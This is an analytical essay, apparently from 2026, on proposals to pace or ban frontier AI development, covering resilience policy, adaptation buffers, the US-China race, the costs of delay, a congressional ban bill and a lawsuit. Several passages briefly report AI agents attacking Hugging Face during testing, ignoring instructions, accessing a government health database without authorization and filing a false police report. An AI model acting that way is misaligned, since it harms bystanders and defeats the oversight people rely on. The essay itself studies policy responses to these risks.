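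STABL's founders write that many AI executives see the technology's power and ignore the obstacles. They place some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same group, because those critics focus on slowing capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. Other people, they write, see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The founders want to take both the power and the obstacles seriously.

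In medicine, for example, enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. Skeptics answer that discovering drugs was never the main constraint, since clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptics but go further, asking whether computer simulation and redesigned regulation could make the trials faster. Amodei had made almost the same suggestion in June.

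As in 2025, the central claim is that human and organizational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit the pace of social transformation. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, and they gave recursive self-improvement a few cautious sentences. In 2026, however, the founders of STABL expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and measuring progress toward self-improvement comes first on their research agenda. The four theses that open the announcement give no timescale, whereas the earlier essay gave a timescale of decades.

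They also now ask more of institutions. The 2025 essay stressed that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy, while the announcement calls for "dramatic institutional change." These statements are compatible, since the drastic policies they reject are mostly restrictions on AI itself, but the second is much less reassuring. If institutions need dramatic reform to cope, slow diffusion has not kept them from falling behind.

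### Resilience as a policy

If most of the harm from AI comes from its use, governments should concentrate their defenses where people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model can't reliably distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Refusing all such requests would make it useless, but accepting them would sometimes help thieves. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work no matter who wrote the message.

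They call the general approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can withstand it and recover. They contrast it with nonproliferation, or limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance through licenses or a ban on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). They object that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Relying on a few closely guarded models would also make the world brittle, because a single theft or shared flaw could defeat the whole defense.

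Most of the resilience measures they list would help however AI develops. These include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that a few are risky. Encouraging open-weight models, for example, would spread defensive tools and prevent a few companies from dominating, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

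In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan described three features that make a government measure extraordinary and require a stronger justification for it: it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal democratic process.

Amodei's proposed waiting period does better on this test than one might expect. Although it is precautionary, Congress would have to pass it as ordinary legislation, and it would bind the companies whose own research creates the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan object to burdening toolmakers for their customers' crimes, but that objection applies much more to limits on what companies may release than to a waiting period. They also accept that company evaluations of models before release, if done well, could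 give defenders time to prepare.

They say governments neglect resilience because it requires ordinary policymaking across many parts of society, which a slow, rigid federal government does badly, and because imposing rules on a few AI companies is easier to justify. They warn that if governments don't invest in resilience, they may resort to restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

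### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more systematic account of adaptation, defining it as reducing the harm to be expected "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability." The definition holds capability and diffusion fixed to distinguish adaptation from changing which capabilities exist (pacing) or who has them (nonproliferation).

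Society can limit the harm from AI by preventing a harmful use, defending against it so that the attempt does no damage, or remedying the damage afterwards. With phishing, prosecuting offenders deters some people from trying, filters stop many of the messages that others send, and a bank can refund a customer who falls for one. A weakness at one of these stages matters less if the others are strong.

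Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI development. They want it because controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and because controls block good uses along with bad ones. Remedies are limited, though, because while a bank can return stolen money, nothing comparable is possible after an engineered pandemic. Protection against the worst dangers therefore has to come almost entirely from avoidance and defense.

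A useful start would be to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, and the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method for doing so. Tests of a model before release predict risk poorly, because risk depends heavily on how widely people deploy the model and which systems they connect it to.

### Adaptation buffers

Resilience takes time to build, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes where that time might come from in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She starts by observing that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any particular level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster will often run on a good laptop a couple of years later.

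A government can therefore track the most advanced AI by watching a handful of companies with enormous data centers. But to stop terrorists from ever using AI to attack a power grid, it has to control access to a fixed level of ability that more and more people can afford. Toner compares this second task to an imaginary world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

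She concludes that governments can't keep such abilities scarce forever but can use the time before they spread. This period, which she calls an adaptation buffer, runs from when people can clearly see a capability coming to when it is widely available. Better forecasting makes it start earlier, and modest restrictions, such as a delay before releasing open-weight models, make it end later.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

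The date the buffer ends can only be estimated. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on a combined measure of hacking skill and performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, anyone could download an equally skilled model from October or November 2026. By Toner's rule of thumb, such a model could not run on a laptop until roughly the spring of 2028.

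Forecasting would not have lengthened this buffer. In April, someone following the trend would have expected AI to reach Mythos Preview's level of skill at exploiting flaws in about November, when the buffer was due to run out.

Defenders clearly still had work to do in late October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures at that time, which people named "Black October," and cites reports that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were trying to fix the internet, but expected the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. The number of disclosures can't show whether attackers or defenders were ahead, because it also rises when defenders look for flaws to repair.

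In this example, pacing could shorten the buffer if it applied only to the leading companies. Suppose they delay a capability by four months while developers of open-weight models carry on as before. Anyone could still download a model with that capability on the original date, but the buffer would shrink from seven months to three. In practice, open-weight developers learn a good deal from the leading companies, so their release would probably slip too, by an unknown amount. Pacing helps defenders most when it also applies to open-weight developers.

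Toner doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. In 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, and her suggestions for using it, such as stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring, are large projects. If several dangers arrived within a few years, she wrote, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape control, because people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

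### One attacker, or one agent

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on widespread adoption. A hacker can use a new capability without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this. They predict gradual change in the labor market because adoption is slow, but their argument about misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in resilience.

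In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models...*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a hopeful case about that balance. He argues that the important question is who adopts new hacking abilities and how fast. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it. They also have a stronger motive to adopt AI, because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization without it. Saxe points out that AI capable of deceiving people had been widely available for a few years without revolutionizing crime.

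But the normal-technology argument's own evidence of slow adoption counts against this. If organizations take years to change their habits, hospitals and water companies will be just as slow to change their security practices, while a criminal gang can switch tools in an afternoon. Large software companies may well adopt as fast as Saxe hopes, but attackers can choose the slowest target.

AI agents that act against instructions pose a harder problem. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organizations would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had proved itself on lesser ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during testing, before they had been trusted with anything important.

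Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that stronger security protects a target whether the attacker is a person or a machine. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026), they discussed the Hugging Face attack and similar cases, including an attempt by agents to upload malicious software to a public repository, and sought a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. Better security at the target would have helped, but the incidents weaken their 2025 claim that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment rather than development. That claim was their reason for thinking the speed of invention mattered so little.

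### Companies that adopt their own tools

Most barriers to adoption are low inside an AI company. The people who build the tool also use it, software tests quickly reveal many of its mistakes, and no regulator has to approve it. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code. In the industry that determines how fast capabilities grow, adoption therefore follows capability with little delay.

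Kapoor and colleagues answer that most of the tasks AI has mastered are ones where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

The result is a reason to doubt that AI can already run a research program alone. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, since AI can greatly speed up research while people still choose the questions. The outside estimate that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed was for humans and AI working together.

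### AI that speeds up its own spread

People had to build products around past technologies, but AI can do some of that building. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that large language models have already made it almost trivial to create a translation app. A capable agent might also work with a firm's existing software, so the firm could benefit without rebuilding its operations the way factories had to for electricity.

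They reply that a shortage of programmers doesn't cause the most stubborn delays. AI can't read knowledge that nobody has written down, and a new drug or economic policy still requires trials on real people, which society has good reasons not to rush. This is persuasive for medicine and driving, but much less so for office work that is mainly text and software. The pace of AI's effects would then vary widely between industries, and a single answer for the whole economy would be misleading.

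STABL's own program further complicates the reply. If its founders succeed in making drug trials faster and institutions more flexible, they will remove some of the delays that now give society time to adjust. They would presumably keep the delays that protect people and remove those that waste time, but the same procedure often does some of each.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks would count against their view. They had not seen any, even where no regulation stood in the way. They called the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to track, because regulators might otherwise intervene too late. If hospitals or power companies began handing important decisions to new models within months of their release, slow adoption would no longer be a reason to let capabilities advance faster than society adapts.

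## The case for keeping up speed

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society can cope with fast progress in AI. Others want fast progress, some because they expect cures and economic growth that any delay would postpone, and many because they fear that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. OpenAI has long argued that people learn to handle AI by using it, and critics of regulation doubt that officials could set a better pace than competition produces.

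Speed is also official policy in the United States. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up President Trump's approach as building faster, regulating less and beating China. The day after Amodei's September essay appeared, Trump dismissed the new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces" describing dangers that wouldn't materialize.

### What a delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023): "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If AI will eventually cure a disease, a year's delay means another year of people dying from it. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and would profit from faster progress. But Amodei also accepts that delay would mean more deaths of this kind, so the disagreement is about what the delay would achieve.

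Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent *B* deaths a year, and a slowdown makes all progress arrive *T* years late. The loss is *B* × *T* lives, because the world spends *T* fewer years with the full benefit. Suppose also that the slowdown lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *r*, and that the catastrophe would kill *N* people. The slowdown saves more lives than it costs if

*r* × *N* > *B* × *T*

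A one-year delay is realistic to test. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 percent cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at runaway speed, by a year. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. For illustration, the table assumes that AI would prevent either a tenth of those deaths or all of them.

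| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 8.3 billion (everyone) | 0.07 percentage points |
| 60 million | 8.3 billion (everyone) | 0.7 percentage points |
| 6 million | 100 million | 6 percentage points |
| 60 million | 100 million | 60 percentage points |
| 6 million | 10 million | 60 percentage points |

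A delay is very hard to justify if AI could kill at most 10 million people. If it could kill everyone, cutting that risk by less than one percentage point would be enough to justify a delay, even if AI would otherwise have abolished death.

The same method works for income. If AI would make the world 10 percent richer, a year's delay would cost a tenth of a year's income. A catastrophe that halved income for twenty years would cost ten years' income, so the delay would break even if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by one percentage point.

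For anyone who takes extinction seriously, then, the size of AI's benefits hardly matters, and the decisive assumption is *r*. It could be close to zero. Larsen and Dean themselves think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. *r* could also be negative, for instance if the delay let a more reckless developer take the lead. In that case, a larger possible catastrophe would be a stronger reason not to delay.

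The benefits are uncertain too. A drug discovered a year later normally reaches patients a year later, however long the trials take. But if AI finds more promising drugs than regulators can process, as Amodei fears, many will have to wait anyway, so a year's delay in discovery will do less harm.

The two sides may also be imagining different futures. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observed that opponents of the AI employees' letter want fast progress, but the pace they have in mind is extremely fast only by historical standards. Someone who expects AI to resemble a very good new industry will put both *B* and *N* low and reasonably see little point in slowing it down.

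### The race with China

Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China on AI and that he wanted it to stay ahead, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*). On this view, an American slowdown would mainly change which country leads. *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that the economic and military incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI development, but that governments can still steer it. Amodei shares much of the concern about China, and his September essay warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world.

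That warning can't have helped his proposal in Beijing. The Chinese government called the September appeals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook," TechRadar reported. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. China was rejecting how the Americans framed the issue, which leaves open whether it would ever accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

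The strength of the argument depends on how far ahead the United States is. Barry found that the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skill. The comparison covers only one skill and only public models. American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer.

Gould and Bostock estimate that Amodei's waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. If the United States is six and a half months ahead and Chinese companies don't slow down at all, that delay would cut its lead to two and a half months, while a one-year delay would put China five and a half months ahead. The argument for keeping up speed is therefore weak against a short waiting period but strong against the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

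But China would probably slow down somewhat too. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill (use as teachers for their own) and less advanced algorithms to steal. The United States would stay ahead through a one-year delay only if Chinese progress slipped by more than five and a half months, and nobody has measured how much it would slip. Chinese companies could not overtake American ones by copying alone, but China's leading developers also do original research.

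A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, uses the same ease of copying to challenge the whole idea of a race. It argues that racing ahead often speeds rivals up, because they quickly copy new AI techniques. It adds that the competition has no finish line, since military AI, for example, involves continually accumulating dangerous capabilities.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* questions how much it would matter who won the AI race. It suggests that China's leader, Xi Jinping, put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler who controlled a superintelligence would have no revolt to fear. This is not very reassuring, because rulers have other reasons for cruelty, and people who couldn't revolt also couldn't correct their ruler's mistakes.

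According to Mowshowitz, Amodei himself answered in November that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress that would tighten controls on chips.

### Whether the two countries could agree

Trump and the strongest advocates of a pause think America's lead over China is short, but they draw opposite conclusions. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead, so the United States can't do it alone. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

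Timing is a serious problem for this plan, because a six-month lead allows about six months of talks, and the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit strategic weapons took two and a half years to negotiate. John Strand, a security company owner, also compared AI to the nuclear arms race when he spoke to TechRadar. He noted that the nuclear powers eventually started discussing limits, but warned that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

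Britain is leading the current attempt at an agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Demis Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026).

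The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could bring the two governments into the same talks. But none of its announced subjects is a limit on speed. Even if every member signed, American companies would still have to worry about Chinese ones overtaking them. The compact would mainly help with pacing indirectly, because governments would need disclosure and independent checks to verify any later agreement to slow down.

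### Learning by using AI

OpenAI releases AI in steps so that everyone can learn from each one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explained that the company had once imagined human-level AI arriving at a single moment, so it had treated even GPT-2, a weak early model, with great caution. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of improving systems, and thought the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one.

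Releasing AI systems early is a direct answer to Collingridge's dilemma. If people can't foresee a technology's effects until they use it, they should start using it while it is weak and mistakes do little harm. Early release also shows where society has yet to adapt. Legislators are unlikely to prepare for abilities that only a few engineers have seen.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons speed might be safer, including that faster work now could make progress smoother and that safety research may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose training stops for a year while companies keep installing chips, and the computing power available for training grows 4.5-fold, its recent yearly rate. When training resumes, the next model can use the whole increase at once, and society gets one big shock instead of several small ones. This is a good argument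 against a sudden halt, but a much weaker one against limits that developers relax gradually.

OpenAI's argument also supports small steps more than fast ones. People need time between releases to notice problems and respond. Even METR's quick report on a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, took about six weeks. If a much stronger model arrives every few weeks, the lessons from each one will be out of date before anyone can apply them.

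Society can learn only from models that companies release. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If the companies continue using these models to build better ones, capability will keep rising while the public learns nothing about it.

OpenAI's leaders have since moved toward limits. On November 30, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how much smarter than humans superintelligence may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold. AI would still advance in steps, but some of the learning would have to happen before each one. OpenAI also makes money from the models it releases, so it had a commercial reason to favor frequent releases, whether or not society learned from them.

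### Whether regulators know enough

Setting a pace means deciding what to slow down and by how much. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is sympathetic to the idea but complains that "no one knows what that means" or how it would work. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and fears they will adopt a flawed version unless somebody works out a better one first. House Speaker Mike Johnson had a similar worry in September, Basu reported. He was willing to bring members back to vote once somebody had a solution, but he didn't want them to pass hasty laws on a subject they didn't understand.

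Larsen and Dean's proposal avoids part of this difficulty because regulators would not need to judge how capable a model is. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosure. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable and only 19 percent to serve customers. An official without deep knowledge of AI could enforce a cap on the first share. But companies would have a strong reason to label research as something else, auditors would need enough expertise to notice, and the official would still have to choose the cap.

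### The regulatory-capture charge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacked Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture." He wrote that testing and auditing impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," and that the plan doesn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half.

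Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. Amodei's June proposal covered only models above a certain level of computing power, and his November principles are for frontier companies. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and customize with few safeguards. As it gets cheaper to build a model with a given level of ability, an exemption based on computing power will cover a growing number of dangerous models. Narrowing the exemption would then impose the costs that Sacks objects to.

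Several writers think pacing would also help the leading companies directly. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere, but notes that pacing would give those companies useful time to deal with imbalances created by rapid model progress. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of its speed limit, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is poor evidence of anyone's motives, but it suggests investors didn't expect the rule to hurt the company.

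Slowing AI development would not necessarily favor the largest companies. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project that would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. Whether a law entrenches the largest companies depends mostly on how Congress writes it, and those companies will lobby Congress during the drafting.

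### Letting companies slow themselves down

Sacks suggests that if Anthropic and OpenAI think progress is too fast, they slow down on their own without forcing their competitors to follow. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic."

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, agrees that each company can pause alone when it has safety concerns (The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026)). In a post quoted in Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026), he argued that developers have "a strong natural incentive" to prevent AI agents from ignoring instructions, because nobody will want agents that do. He also counts legal liability as a safeguard. Meta had already held back its Muse model, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for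 Months* (2026).

Meta's delay shows that a company can slow down without a law, but it is weak evidence about whether a leading company would give up its lead. Anthropic is a leading company, and partly because of competition, it adopted a much shorter waiting period than Amodei wants for everyone.

Zuckerberg's argument about incentives works best when the customer is harmed, but Hugging Face was a bystander in OpenAI's test. Liability can cover bystanders, and Amodei wants to keep it, but he argues that it isn't enough alone. A company can't pay for damage many times larger than its assets, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court in which to sue it.

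The opponents of pacing have interests at least as strong as Amodei's. *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) points out that Meta is trying to catch up with its competitors. Meta could close the distance if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down voluntarily, but a law that bound everyone would remove that opportunity. Jensen Huang, who said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*), heads Nvidia, which sells them the chips. Ravi Kumar S, who published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026) in TIME, runs Cognizant, which earns money by helping other businesses adopt technology. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and Anthropic's share price doesn't make Amodei's wrong either.

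### Why someone who wants speed might favor pacing

Venkatesh Rao argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that people who want fast progress should support pacing. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI," adapts a military saying that haste causes mistakes that waste more time than it saves.

A fast developer can fall behind a more careful one if it loses enough time to accidents. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo, and OpenAI lost time when it paused its model training after the attack on Hugging Face. For example, a developer that improves by 2 units a year but loses one year in three to accidents and their aftermath averages about 1.3 units a year. A careful developer that gains a steady 1.5 units a year will overtake it.

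This argument appeals even to people who don't believe AI could cause extinction, because an accident only has to be bad enough to provoke a shutdown. A serious accident could also lead to much harsher rules than any Amodei has proposed. But a careful developer benefits only if going slower prevents accidents, and going slower might not have prevented the faulty test behind the Hugging Face attack.

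## The case for a ban, and distrust of companies that offer to slow down

Under pacing, AI companies would still be working toward superintelligence, only more slowly. Some critics think nobody should build it, or at least not until scientists know how to do so safely. Others object mainly to the companies choosing the speed, whatever it is.

Many people both support a ban and distrust the companies, but the two views would lead to different reactions in some hypothetical cases. A government project to build superintelligence would alarm supporters of a ban as much as a private one, while people who distrust the companies might welcome government control. If Anthropic somehow proved that it could build superintelligence safely, most supporters of a ban would lose their main objection, but people who distrust the companies would still ask why Anthropic should own it.

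### The superintelligence statement

The one-sentence October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with scientific consensus and public buy-in. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist.

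A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the ban would require companies to wait until somebody showed it was safe to continue, unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists reasons for a ban that range from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction. The organizers don't oppose AI in general and expect AI tools to help solve pressing problems.

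The sentence leaves open who would judge the consensus or measure the buy-in. That vagueness probably helped Bannon and Prince Harry sign the same text, but a legislature would have to resolve it. The ban might also be permanent, because some scientists doubt that anyone can control a system much more intelligent than people, and if they are right, the consensus needed to lift it would never come.

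### Why a slower race could end the same way

Supporters of a ban think developers have no dependable way to control a superintelligent system, and that building one a few months later, still without a way to control it, would lead to the same disaster. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

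A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the length of the delay. Suppose superintelligence is two years away, and the research needed to control it could take any length of time up to twenty years, all equally likely. Suppose also that, if a ban collapses, developers would still need two years to reach superintelligence.

| Policy | Chance that researchers finish in time |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10% |
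| Four-month delay | 12% |
| Two-year delay | 20% |
| Ban with a 30% chance of collapsing each year | 24% |
| Ban with a 5% chance of collapsing each year | 69% |

Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to cause a delay of roughly four months, which hardly helps. A durable ban helps enormously, but a fragile one helps little more than the "year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

If control is an easier problem and the research could take at most four years, a two-year delay would raise the chance of success from 50 percent to 100 percent, and nobody would need a ban. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and supporters of a ban is therefore about how long the research will take, which nobody knows.

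The example also assumes that safety research continues at full speed during a ban. Amodei would question this, because he thinks researchers learn about dangerous AI mainly by studying capable models.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to make such a ban American law. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty," a term that usually means forced dissolution.

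Casar complained that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck." In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors also say that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have taken no meaningful steps to honor their own commitments. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar commitments in 2025. This criticism was a little harsh even in September, since OpenAI had paused training after the Hugging Face attack.

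The definitions are the bill's weakest part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The October statement concerned AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar. Current models already match people at many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that AI met the bill's definition some time ago.

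The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. It lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that this would outlaw existing models (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. In their press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to do both. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

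The sponsors present their pause as temporary, but the ban on precursors has no stated end. Even if they mean to stop current development, the ban could do so for longer than the pause would. A company might be able to make its model legal again, since the sponsors' summary has the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That could work for some traits, but it would be very hard for automated AI research, which uses many of the same programming skills that customers pay for.

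The word "possess" is another problem. Read literally, it could cover anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model that is good at hacking. It could also cover safety researchers, who would lose the systems they need to study unless the law exempted them.

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, thinking it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would need to define the term, which Schlangen points out appears only once in the current bill, with no explanation. Congress would have to decide how much AI research a company may hand over to AI.

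### The lawsuit

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Congress had not imposed such a ban.

They rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair and unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. As of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

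Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies' leaders. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly," and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They also cite a November stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

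People reasonably give extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker's interests. The filing is a good example, because companies have to warn investors about risks. But talk of enormous power can also attract investors, and a remark from 2015 is poor evidence about systems that didn't exist yet.

The plaintiffs have firmer evidence in recent incidents, such as an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and an AI model's false report to the Philadelphia police. These are real failures, but a court could deal with each separately. To win a freeze, the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that developing new models is itself unlawful or unfair, and the judge would then have to decide what counts as a new model. An order would also bind only the defendants, leaving smaller American companies and all Chinese ones free to continue.

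### Whether a ban could last

A ban would be easiest to enforce at the start, while only a few companies can train the most advanced models. Helen Toner's argument about nonproliferation implies that enforcement would get harder each year.

A law could limit the computing power used to train a model, because computing power is much easier to measure than intelligence. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, the computing power needed for a given result will fall each year to a third of what it was the year before, and to 1/243 after five years. The government would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and would eventually be inspecting ordinary businesses and universities. Progress in algorithms would probably slow if the big companies stopped their research, but it wouldn't stop.

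Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is less useful when it comes to enforcement, because a bomb requires scarce material, while anyone can copy a model's weights once they leak.

The bill would also require the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But the American ban would take effect whether or not China agreed. Lifland's plan at least allows the United States to resume development if talks fail, although that makes the ban less durable.

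### Karpf's objection to Amodei

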